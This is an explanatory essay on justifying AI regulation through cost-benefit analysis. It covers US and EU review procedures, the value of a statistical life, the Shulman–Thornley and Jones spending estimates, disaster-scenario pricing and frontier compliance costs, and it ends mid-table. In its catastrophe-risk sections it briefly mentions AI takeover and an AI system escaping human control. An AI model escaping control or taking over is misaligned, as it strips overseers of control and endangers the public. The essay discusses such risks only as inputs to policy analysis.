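# Cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation and the case for targeting frontier models

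## What does it mean to justify an AI rule by its costs and benefits?

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for judging whether a government should adopt a rule. An analyst estimates what the rule would prevent and what it would cost, expresses both in money as far as possible, and compares the result with what would happen without the rule. US agencies have used this method for decades in areas such as air pollution and vehicle standards. In 2020 the White House budget office told them to use it when regulating artificial intelligence (AI).

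One argument about AI policy uses cost-benefit analysis to make two claims. The first is that a government should adopt an AI rule only if the harm it prevents is worth more than the rule's total cost. The second is that rules for the few companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, pass this test more easily than rules for everyone else who builds or uses AI. A frontier rule binds a handful of rich firms and aims to prevent very large losses, while a broad law such as the European Union's AI Act also puts duties on small firms whose products could do only modest damage.

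Someone can accept cost-benefit analysis without favouring rules on frontier models, or favour those rules without accepting the analysis. An economist could agree that a rule's benefits must exceed its costs, but think that biased hiring software does real harm today while an AI catastrophe is too speculative to put a value on. For her, the test would favour rules on hiring software over rules on frontier models. Other people want frontier rules but reject the test, because they do not think a risk of mass death should be traded for cheaper software, however large the savings. Whether the method is sound is partly an ethical question, but how well frontier rules do under it depends mostly on estimates of their costs and benefits.

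### Models, systems and uses

A model is a trained network, a large file of numbers that turns an input into an output. A system is a product that someone builds on a model by adding instructions, filters, an interface and perhaps access to other software. A use is what someone does with the system. The same model can be used in a chatbot that drafts letters and in a program that ranks job applicants, but only the ranking program can keep someone from getting a job.

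A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago is an ordinary one now. Lawmakers need a threshold that companies can check in advance, and they usually base it on a proxy such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Everything else is non-frontier AI, a varied group that includes small general models, narrow predictive tools such as credit scoring, and specialised scientific models.

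Some laws regulate models and others regulate uses. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government if they trained models above a certain amount of compute, until President Trump repealed it in January 2025. Eighteen US states have made it a crime to create nonconsensual deepfake pornography with generative AI, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the offence is the same whichever model the offender uses. The EU AI Act does both, with duties for the most capable general-purpose models and separate duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Rules on uses can target the harm directly, but somebody has to police a great many users. Regulating models means overseeing only a few developers, though the drafters have to guess what other people will do with the product.

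### How the test works

A cost-benefit analysis starts from a baseline, the world without the proposed rule. The baseline includes existing laws on negligence, fraud and product safety, and some care that companies take on their own. Only changes in costs and benefits from that baseline count. If developers already run a certain safety test voluntarily, a law requiring it prevents little extra harm and causes little extra spending.

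For frontier AI, the baseline can be hard to establish. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (September 2026) that the White House had not published the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalised in August. An outside analyst estimating the cost of a mandatory testing rule at that point could not have known how much testing the companies had already agreed to.

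From the baseline the analyst estimates how far the rule would lower the chance of a harm, multiplies that reduction by the size of the loss, and subtracts the costs:

net benefit = (risk without the rule − risk with the rule) × loss − (compliance cost + forgone benefit + enforcement cost)

A hypothetical rule requires developers to test for a fault that could bring down a payment network. A collapse would cost $10 billion, and the rule lowers its probability from 2% a year to 1.5%. That reduction of half a percentage point is worth $50 million a year. The rule also imposes $20 million in compliance cost (what firms spend on tests and records), $15 million in forgone benefit (the value of products that arrive late or never) and $5 million for inspectors, so its benefits exceed its costs by $10 million. If the forgone benefit were $30 million, the costs would exceed the benefits by $5 million,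 even though the technology would be just as dangerous. An analyst who does not trust the probabilities can instead calculate how much risk the rule would have to remove to cover its costs, which is called break-even analysis.

A cost-benefit analysis of an AI rule counts the benefits of AI that the rule would prevent as costs, and the risks of AI that it would reduce as benefits. The Cato Institute describes the lost benefits as opportunity cost. In the short run, this cost is the expense of administering the rule plus the output people give up because of it. In the long run, it is the products and discoveries that never appear. These long-run losses may well be the largest cost of an AI rule, but nobody can observe them, just as nobody can observe a catastrophe that a rule prevented. Compliance costs produce invoices, so they tend to be measured best, whether or not they are the largest.

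### Margins, outsiders, deaths and delay

Economists weigh the costs and benefits of each addition to a rule, which they call marginal analysis, as well as the rule's totals. Suppose a first week of safety testing costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, a second week costs the same and prevents $2 million, and a third costs the same and prevents $500,000. Three weeks together prevent $7.5 million of harm for $3 million, but the best rule stops at two weeks because the third costs twice as much as the harm it prevents. This matters for AI because a law's total benefits can exceed its total costs even if some of the duties it imposes cost more than they are worth.

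A government also needs a reason to think that companies will not take the right precautions on their own. The usual reason is external harm, which is harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. For example, a safeguard might cost a developer $3 million and avert $10 million of expected damage, of which only $1 million would fall on the developer. The company would not buy the safeguard, and society would lose an expected $7 million as a result. A company has much more reason to act on its own when the damage falls on paying customers who can see it and leave, so a rule adds less in those cases.

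Analysts convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use a figure of about that size. It measures what people give up to avoid small risks, not what a particular person's life is worth. The figure has never been uniform. The Congressional Research Service notes in *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* that the 2003 federal guidance cites studies with values from $1 million to $10 million and leaves the choice to the agencies. At $10 million per life, a rule that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 5,000 people prevents five expected deaths, a benefit of $50 million.

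Costs and benefits in later years count for less than those today, and the discount rate determines how much less. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews federal rules for the White House, uses a rate of 7% to tally regulatory costs. In the worked example in OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, an ongoing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million in 2024 terms if it begins in 2025 and $163 million if it begins in 2027. The effect is much larger over long periods. Averting a billion dollars of harm thirty years from now is worth about $550 million today at a rate of 2% and about $130 million at 7%.

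A high discount rate tends to count against a safety rule, because firms pay for safety tests now and the harm would come later. The effect is smaller the sooner the harm is expected. A billion dollars of harm five years from now is worth about $906 million today at a 2% rate and $713 million at 7%. That difference is many times smaller than the uncertainty about the probability of an AI disaster, so people who think the danger is near have little reason to argue about discount rates.

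### Review in the United States

US agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since February 1981, when President Reagan issued Executive Order 12291. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which kept the requirement. An agency drafts a rule and a regulatory impact analysis and sends both to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget. OIRA's staff negotiate changes with the agency, which then publishes the proposal and takes public comments. Once the rule is final, anyone it injures can sue if they have legal grounds.

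Rules with effects of at least $100 million a year, called "economically significant", get the most scrutiny. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counts 345 such rules in the government's 2026 agenda, up from 243 in spring 2025. The institute, which favours deregulation, attributes the increase to deregulation, since an agency often has to write a new rule to loosen an old one. The procedure therefore applies to loosening rules as well as tightening them. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), on a proposal to revise emission standards for oil and gas sites, includes the usual baseline, compliance costs, health and welfare effects, and closing comparison of costs and benefits. It projects a dollar gain in economic surplus for 2027 to 2050 and an increase in emissions.

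OMB's instructions for such documents are in Circular A-4. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of a later draft, credits the circular with giving OIRA a durable framework through six administrations. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, replacing the older discount rates of 3% and 7% with 2%. In its draft, the administration also told analysts to account for people's aversion to risk, and to count effects abroad where doing so would encourage other countries to act as well. Both changes would have strengthened the case for rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

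The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The White House ordered this in Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). President Trump also revoked the Biden order behind the rewrite, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* treats that revocation as the loss of several improvements. The 2003 circular therefore governs in late 2026. It still permits break-even analysis, which suits harms whose probability nobody can estimate well.

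Executive Order 14192 added a different requirement. For each new regulation, agencies must identify at least ten existing ones to eliminate (Federal Register, 2025). The stated aim is to reduce what private parties spend on compliance. The invented payment-network rule above has a net benefit of $10 million, but under this kind of cost budget the agency must offset the rule's compliance cost elsewhere, and the $50 million of harm it prevents doesn't count toward that offset. Someone who believes that the benefits of AI rules should exceed their costs has no particular reason to support the ten-for-one requirement, because it can block rules that meet that standard.

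### The 2020 memorandum on AI

The most detailed US attempt to adapt cost-benefit analysis to AI is memorandum M-21-06 of November 2020, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. OMB director Vought (2020) told agencies to begin by identifying a problem that calls for federal regulation, such as a market failure or a threat to civil liberties. They should then estimate the benefits and costs of each alternative, both in physical units (such as accidents avoided) and in money, and describe in words whatever they cannot quantify. Vought wanted a tiered approach, in which how strict a rule is should depend on the degree of risk and the consequences of success and failure. The tiers included doing nothing, pilot programmes and voluntary standards.

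Its most useful idea is that agencies should compare an AI application with the system it would replace, taking into account the kinds of error each makes and the risk that people already tolerate. If doctors miss five cancers in a hundred and a program misses three, a rule that keeps the program out of clinics results in two more missed cancers per hundred, however unsettling the program's mistakes may be. Vought concluded that regulations should presumably permit an application that lowers the risk people would otherwise face, and warned against holding AI to "an impossibly high standard".

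The memorandum is of limited help to the argument about frontier models because it deals with "narrow" AI, systems that learn specialised tasks in one domain, and appeared two years before ChatGPT. The comparison with an existing system works well for a diagnostic tool but badly for a general-purpose model, which replaces no single thing. The memorandum's practical effect is also doubtful. Brookings, in *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, found the document reasoned and its scope reasonable, but was concerned about its long-term effect on AI regulation. Agencies with relevant powers had until May 2021 to submit plans. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) amounts to one sentence stating that the department had no information to give in response.

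### Could review stop a frontier rule?

If a federal agency wrote a strict rule for frontier developers, an unfavourable cost-benefit analysis would probably not stop it. Agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during OIRA review, for any reason, and can resubmit them. Many analyses are a few pages of qualitative discussion that staff wrote after settling the rule, which gives OIRA little evidence to assess. OIRA has more influence on narrow technical rules, where a good model can show that a limit should be slightly higher or lower. It has the least influence when the White House badly wants a rule.

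Courts are a bigger obstacle. About 30% of the regulations that opponents challenge in court fail there, and by one measure agencies in the first Trump administration lost about 90% of the time. But most of these cases are decided on procedure or on the limits of an agency's legal powers. When judges review the substance of an analysis, they apply the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, which requires the agency to give a reason for each choice it made. A debatable reason is usually enough. An agency can also explain that it could not quantify the benefits. This approach has been accepted for rules meant to prevent financial crises, which, like AI catastrophes, are rare, damaging and hard to predict.

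These figures deserve some caution because they leave out rules that agencies weakened or never drafted because they expected trouble. They also mostly predate the ten-for-one requirement and the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The procedure also covers only agency rules, so Congress and state legislatures can pass statutes without any such analysis. Much of the activity has been in the states, where legislatures considered more than 600 AI bills in 2024 and fewer than 100 became law, according to figures that the Cato Institute cites.

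An analysis that gets through review can still be badly wrong. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports that when researchers corrected the assumptions and accounting errors in the EPA's case for abolishing those standards, the projected net benefit became a net loss of $670 billion. Analysts of frontier AI have far less data than the decades of records on car prices, fuel use and accidents, and small changes in their inputs will change the result at least as much.

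The main purpose of some rules is to change who gets what. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, relays a complaint by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that OIRA's version of cost-benefit analysis gives no useful guidance on tax and transfer rules because it ignores their distributional goals. Some AI rules are similar. If a rule against biased hiring software moves a job from one applicant to another of equal ability, the total money in the economy barely changes, so adding up costs and benefits will show the compliance cost and almost no benefit. That is a reason for caution when such a rule appears to fail. M-21-06 tells agencies to consider distribution and fairness but gives no method for weighing them against dollars.

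### Impact assessment in the European Union

In the EU, the European Commission drafts laws, and its staff write an impact assessment before it proposes one with significant effects. They define the problem, describe what would happen without new EU action, and compare several options, including their costs to businesses and public authorities. They estimate effects in money where they can, but the Commission is not required to show that benefits exceed costs in euros. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of the draft assessment. It gave the first draft of the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and accepted a revised version in March 2021. The options in that assessment ranged from a voluntary labelling scheme to mandatory requirements for all AI systems. The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk uses and voluntary codes of conduct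 for the rest.

The legal standard behind this is proportionality. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, EU action must not go beyond what is necessary to achieve the aims of the treaties. Courts applying this principle check whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether a less burdensome measure would have worked as well, and whether the burdens are out of proportion to the aim. For legislation that involves complex political and economic choices, the EU's Court of Justice intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

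Proportionality is thus an easier test to pass than cost-benefit analysis in one important way, because it largely takes the aim as given. Suppose the cheapest way to remove a certain risk costs €50 million, and the expected harm from that risk is €20 million. The measure may be proportionate, because nothing cheaper would remove the risk, but its costs would still exceed its benefits by €30 million.

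The assessment also covers only what the Commission proposes. Its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no special regime for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states in the Council added duties for those models, with stricter ones for the most capable, during negotiations in 2022 and 2023. Under a 2016 agreement, Parliament and the Council assess the impact of their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. The options that the Commission's economists compared in 2021 therefore did not include the part of the Act closest to a frontier rule.

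## What is it worth to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe?

A few authors have used the value of a statistical life to calculate what a country should pay to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Their estimates range from tens of billions of dollars a year to several trillion. Much of the variation comes from their assumptions about how much spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

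### A case that counts only people now alive

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, by Shulman and Thornley, evaluates catastrophe prevention with the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety. Many other arguments for preventing catastrophes appeal to future generations, since human extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can do without this appeal. If governments followed it strictly, they would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that.

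They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take the odds mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe. If every decade is equally dangerous, 17% a century is about 1.85% a decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, and each American's risk of dying in one over a decade is at least 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the figure to about 1%, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

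AI contributes more than half of the 17%, and without AI the risk for the century would be about 8%. Ord's 10% for AI is the product of two guesses, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that such AI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. An AI takeover that left most people alive would count towards Ord's figure without killing 5 billion people, so converting his numbers to deaths may overstate the toll.

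Shulman and Thornley then propose a ten-year programme for the US government. Its parts cost about $320 billion, which they round up to "less than $400 billion":

- about $176 billion for biodefence, extending the Biden administration's 2023 budget request to ten years
- about $122 billion for a network that would monitor wastewater and waterways for new pathogens
- less than $1 billion for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention
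- up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk
- up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

They assume that the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They do not fully defend this number, but they ask the reader to imagine a thousand versions of the present world and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

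Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, they are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. With less cautious inputs (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

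This last calculation does not use the 17% figure, which only makes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points look modest. Someone who thinks Ord's numbers are ten times too high can do the same calculation, but the programme would then have to remove more than half of the decade's risk, which is much harder to believe.

AI also receives only about 3% of the money. Most of the programme is aimed at pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley show that this part would pay for itself just by preventing outbreaks like COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The AI part has no comparable record to support it. On their most cautious figures, $10 billion spent on AI alone would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but achieving it depends on whether the research works.

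### Jones's model of how much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (Jones 2025) considers only AI. In a 2024 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In the 2025 paper, he assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and asks what share of its income a country should spend on making AI safer.

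The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of the people at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar sacrifice to reduce its risk could be worthwhile. The value of a statistical life also supports large spending. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000).

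In the model, one typical person divides her income between consumption and safety. A single catastrophe may strike at the end of a period of about ten years, and spending on safety makes it less likely. She should keep spending until another dollar of safety adds only as much expected future life as it takes away in enjoyment now. Jones rearranges this condition into a short formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

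Here s is the share of income that she spends on safety. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk itself is δ, and v is the value of her remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts in values that he considers low: 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 for the value of life, since $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. The result is

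0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP.

The fuller version of the model replaces the 0.01 with a curve. Jones supposes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With these values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This is far above 1.8% mainly because the curve makes spending much more effective, with an η of 0.275 at the optimum.

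The table gives Jones's results when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
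| Catastrophe is 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with values drawn at random. He drew the initial risk from between 0% and 2%, the value of life from between $5 million and $15 million, and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. Over 10 million runs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs.

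The best amount to spend was zero in 33.1% of runs. This happens when the risk is small or when spending does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, the best amount falls to zero if spending is made a fifth as effective or if the initial risk is lowered from 1% to 0.1%.

Later versions kept these figures. In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal", which he softened to "could be optimal" by March. In the abstract of the published chapter, he again says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. In slides from August 2025, he called $100 billion "straightforward to justify". Gilson (2026), in a Stanford article from January, reports that Jones still favours spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

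The calibrated figures in the March version are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting point. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the formula counts ten years of spending as only one. If all ten years are counted, the first dollar spent buys about 40 cents' worth of safety at the baseline values, and the best amount to spend is nothing. The same correction would make zero the best amount in more of the 10 million runs and lower the average.

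Corrected in the same way, the rough formula still gives a positive amount, about 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years, or some $56 billion a year. This is because a fixed η implies that the first small sums achieve a lot, whereas in the fuller model even the first dollar achieves rather little. The case for spending on AI safety therefore depends heavily on whether cheap and effective measures exist.

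Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones's baseline about how much spending can lower the risk. They expect $400 billion to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With Jones's curve, the same sum would lower it by less than 0.005 points. The programmes differ, since most of Shulman and Thornley's money goes on pandemics, but a twentyfold difference in risk reduction per dollar matters more than any plausible dispute about the value of a life.

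Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also model this choice in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large investments in safety, and that in some cases a typical person would prefer that transformative AI not be developed at all.

### How likely is the catastrophe?

Ord's 10% and Jones's 1% are judgements, and other careful people have arrived at much lower numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists debated risks to humanity with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

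Spread evenly over the period, the specialists' figure comes to about 0.4% a decade and the superforecasters' to about 0.05%. With Jones's other baseline values, his formula as published gives an optimal spending level of about 5% of GDP a year for the specialists' figure and zero for the superforecasters'.

Even the superforecasters' risk estimate is large by the standards of ordinary regulation. A risk of 0.05% a decade means about 160,000 expected American deaths, worth $1.6 trillion at $10 million each. A programme that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth up to $160 billion. At this low estimate, spending several percent of GDP would be hard to justify, but cheaper measures that work could still be worthwhile.

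It is unclear which group to trust. Superforecasters have the better record on ordinary political and economic questions. AI specialists know the technology, but some chose the field because they were already worried about AI. The economist Joshua Gans noticed a similar sorting at the conference where Jones presented his paper. He writes in *I think we will be ok* that those who saw a good chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone were more likely than not to be based in Silicon Valley.

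Events since 2022 count somewhat against the superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the median specialist in the tournament had expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. But the superforecasters may still be right that AI is unlikely to kill everyone, even though they underestimated how fast it would improve.

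Surveys of AI researchers give higher numbers. Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,700 of them in 2023, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Jones cites the survey as evidence that the risk deserves attention. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is more doubtful. His *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* lists biases that could distort the answers, such as overconfidence and the framing of the questions. It also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Shulman and Thornley report that small changes of wording in an older survey moved the answers by implausible amounts.

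The definitions differ too. In the 2022 round of these surveys, the median researcher put the probability of human extinction or humanity's "permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5%. An analyst cannot multiply that 5% by the value of a statistical life, because some of the outcomes it covers would leave people alive.

The economic studies of 2025 and 2026 contain little new evidence about the size of the risk. Shulman and Thornley updated their chapter in 2025 but still take their estimate of AI risk from Ord's 2020 book. Jones's 1% is an assumption, and he told Gilson in 2026 that "we don't quite know what the risk is". One of the few new numbers is a 2025 forecast from the prediction website Metaculus, cited by Shulman and Thornley, which gives a 33% chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. The forecast covers every cause,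 so it does not show how much of the danger comes from AI.

### Can a price for small risks cover the death of everyone?

Agencies derive the value of a statistical life from small risks, often a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying within a year. For example, they study how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs or how much people spend on smoke alarms. Shulman and Thornley stay fairly close to risks of that size, since their programme lowers each American's chance of death by about 5.5 in 10,000 over a decade. Jones's 1% risk is a hundred times the usual size, and many households could not pay $100,000 to avoid it. He allows for this by assuming that losing each further dollar harms a person more than losing the one before.

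The method fails if an analyst applies it to certain extinction. At $10 million per life, saving all 330 million Americans would be worth $3.3 quadrillion, which is more than a hundred years of US GDP and more than any country could pay. The $10 million figure makes sense for small changes in the probability of a disaster, which are what most policies would produce.

A harder problem is that everyone would die together. If 10,000 people each face a separate 1-in-10,000 risk of death, about one of them will die, and the others will still have their families and institutions. If they all face the same event, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, so standard cost-benefit analysis puts the same value on both risks. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is equal to the death of all individuals.

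Most people who object to applying the usual dollar value of preventing a death to extinction think that value is too low, because they consider extinction worse than the same number of ordinary deaths. Jones found that adding a single future generation, no larger than the present one, nearly doubled the optimal spending in his model. Shulman and Thornley point out that the way people die can matter too. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die, and dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered plague could also be considered worse.

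Some catastrophes would not kill people. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment, extreme concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment people find in work. The value of a statistical life does not cover these harms, so an analyst who wanted to include them would need another way to price them.

None of this shows that a particular law is worth having. The AI spending that Shulman and Thornley discuss would go to research and to work on norms and institutions. In Jones's model, a typical person buys safety as she might buy insurance, and the model leaves out inspections, reporting duties and product delays. Lashkari points out that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how it develops, but Jones's formula has no term for the benefits lost as a result.

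Jones gives a reason for governments to act. He told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race ahead whatever its rivals do, even though all of them might be safer if they all slowed down. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. But knowing what lower risk is worth helps us judge a law only once someone has estimated how much that law would lower the risk.

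### Estimating losses from disasters that have never happened

The size and frequency of AI disasters are hard to estimate because nobody has records comparable to the millions of past accidents a car insurer can consult. CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes a federal database of AI incidents to help fill the gap, and notes that even the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Such a database would help with estimating common failures, but would be of little use for estimating the risk of a catastrophe unlike anything already in it.

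Some proposals would put a price on extreme risk anyway. Trout (2024) wants a government agency to estimate the harm from various disasters and charge a risk-based fee for each training run by developers above a compute threshold. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a return for the risk of losing their money in a disaster. Developers with weak safety practices would pay a higher rate. Both schemes require someone to estimate the losses first.

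Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to do it. They argue that the trouble with frontier AI goes beyond unknown probabilities, because nobody can even list all the things that might go wrong. They sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Their method is meant to move disasters out of the unimagined group and then estimate the cost of each one. It has six steps:

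1. An agency writes a detailed story of one disaster, including who does what, where and when. The agency could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit.
2. A group of underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real incidents and update their estimates for those.
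4. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure for the expected loss from disasters that people have either seen or imagined.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimates.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats from the second step.

In one example, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with the help of an AI model and spreads it in twenty New York subway cars, which carry 5,000 people before the system shuts down. If underwriters estimated that such a disaster had a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $60 billion, it would add $30 million a year to the expected loss. A second scenario with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and a cost of $1 trillion would add another $100 million a year.

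The design separates the storytellers from the underwriters, which is important because a vivid story can make an event seem likelier than it is. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story can more easily give it a very low probability. The stories may also suggest safeguards. In the subway example, an AI company could watch for suspicious requests about toxic molecules and alert security agencies, which could then check laboratories for the necessary materials.

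Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who does not speculate will underestimate the risk. She might, for example, think of only a quarter of the $130 million in expected losses above. But they measure her error against the method's own estimates, because there have been no real disasters to check those estimates against. If the underwriters' estimates were far too high, her lower number could be closer to the truth.

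The paper discusses this danger. In its model, underwriters correct an exaggerated scenario only if they become more accurate as scenarios become more extreme. That is a demanding assumption, because underwriters have the least experience with extreme events. The model also treats disasters as independent, although a power grid failure could bring down the financial system. Publishing the scenarios is also risky, because terrorists can read them.

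The United States already runs a simpler exercise of this kind for terrorism. Under a 2002 law, the federal government shares the losses from very large attacks with private insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has collected data from these insurers every year, and as part of this it describes an imaginary attack and asks what it would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, is the lead author of both this proposal and *Dark Speculation*.

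In the 2026 terrorism scenario, hijackers crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers work out the total losses and how much they and the government would each pay. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% of the relevant firms respond. Losses in another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, came to more than $240 billion. The terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, so an AI version would not need to be very useful to be worth trying.

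The paper acknowledges that its approach might not scale, because an AI disaster could be global and one failure could set off others. It argues that a cyberattack or a biological weapon does the same kinds of damage whether or not AI played a part, so insurers can draw on what they already know. This is a good answer for those two dangers, but a weaker one for an AI system that escapes human control, because insurers have never dealt with anything like it.

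Insurers in the terrorism exercise estimate what the attack would cost but not how likely it is. Their figures cover losses such as property damage, business interruption and worker injuries, but omit most of the value that an agency would put on the lives lost. An AI version would have to add probabilities, as in *Dark Speculation*, to produce an expected loss. The cost figures alone would still be enough for a break-even analysis. If a disaster would cost $240 billion, a rule that costs $120 million a year breaks even by lowering the annual probability of that disaster by 1 in 2,000.

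## What does regulating frontier developers cost, and how much risk must it remove?

Rules for frontier developers can require extra work, such as testing models and writing reports, and can delay their products. The extra work looks fairly cheap, since published estimates put it at around a million dollars per model or per company, while developers spend hundreds of millions on a single model. Delays could cost far more than the extra work.

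### Testing and paperwork

In December 2023, as EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act, the non-profit Future Society estimated in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* that strict rules for general-purpose models would cost a developer between 0.07% and 1.34% of its investment in a model. The estimate is based on Article 28b, a European Parliament draft that was the most demanding text under negotiation, so it does not describe the final Act.

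The Future Society's estimate adds up three costs. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, internal testing would take five extra people three months and cost the developer €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. An outside evaluation would cost about €101,000, and technical documentation and a quality-management system another €360,000. For larger models, The Future Society assumed that internal testing takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute. Outside evaluation costs about four times as much at 10^26 FLOP as at 10^24, and documentation and quality management cost the same for every model.

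| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment per model | Extra cost of complying | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
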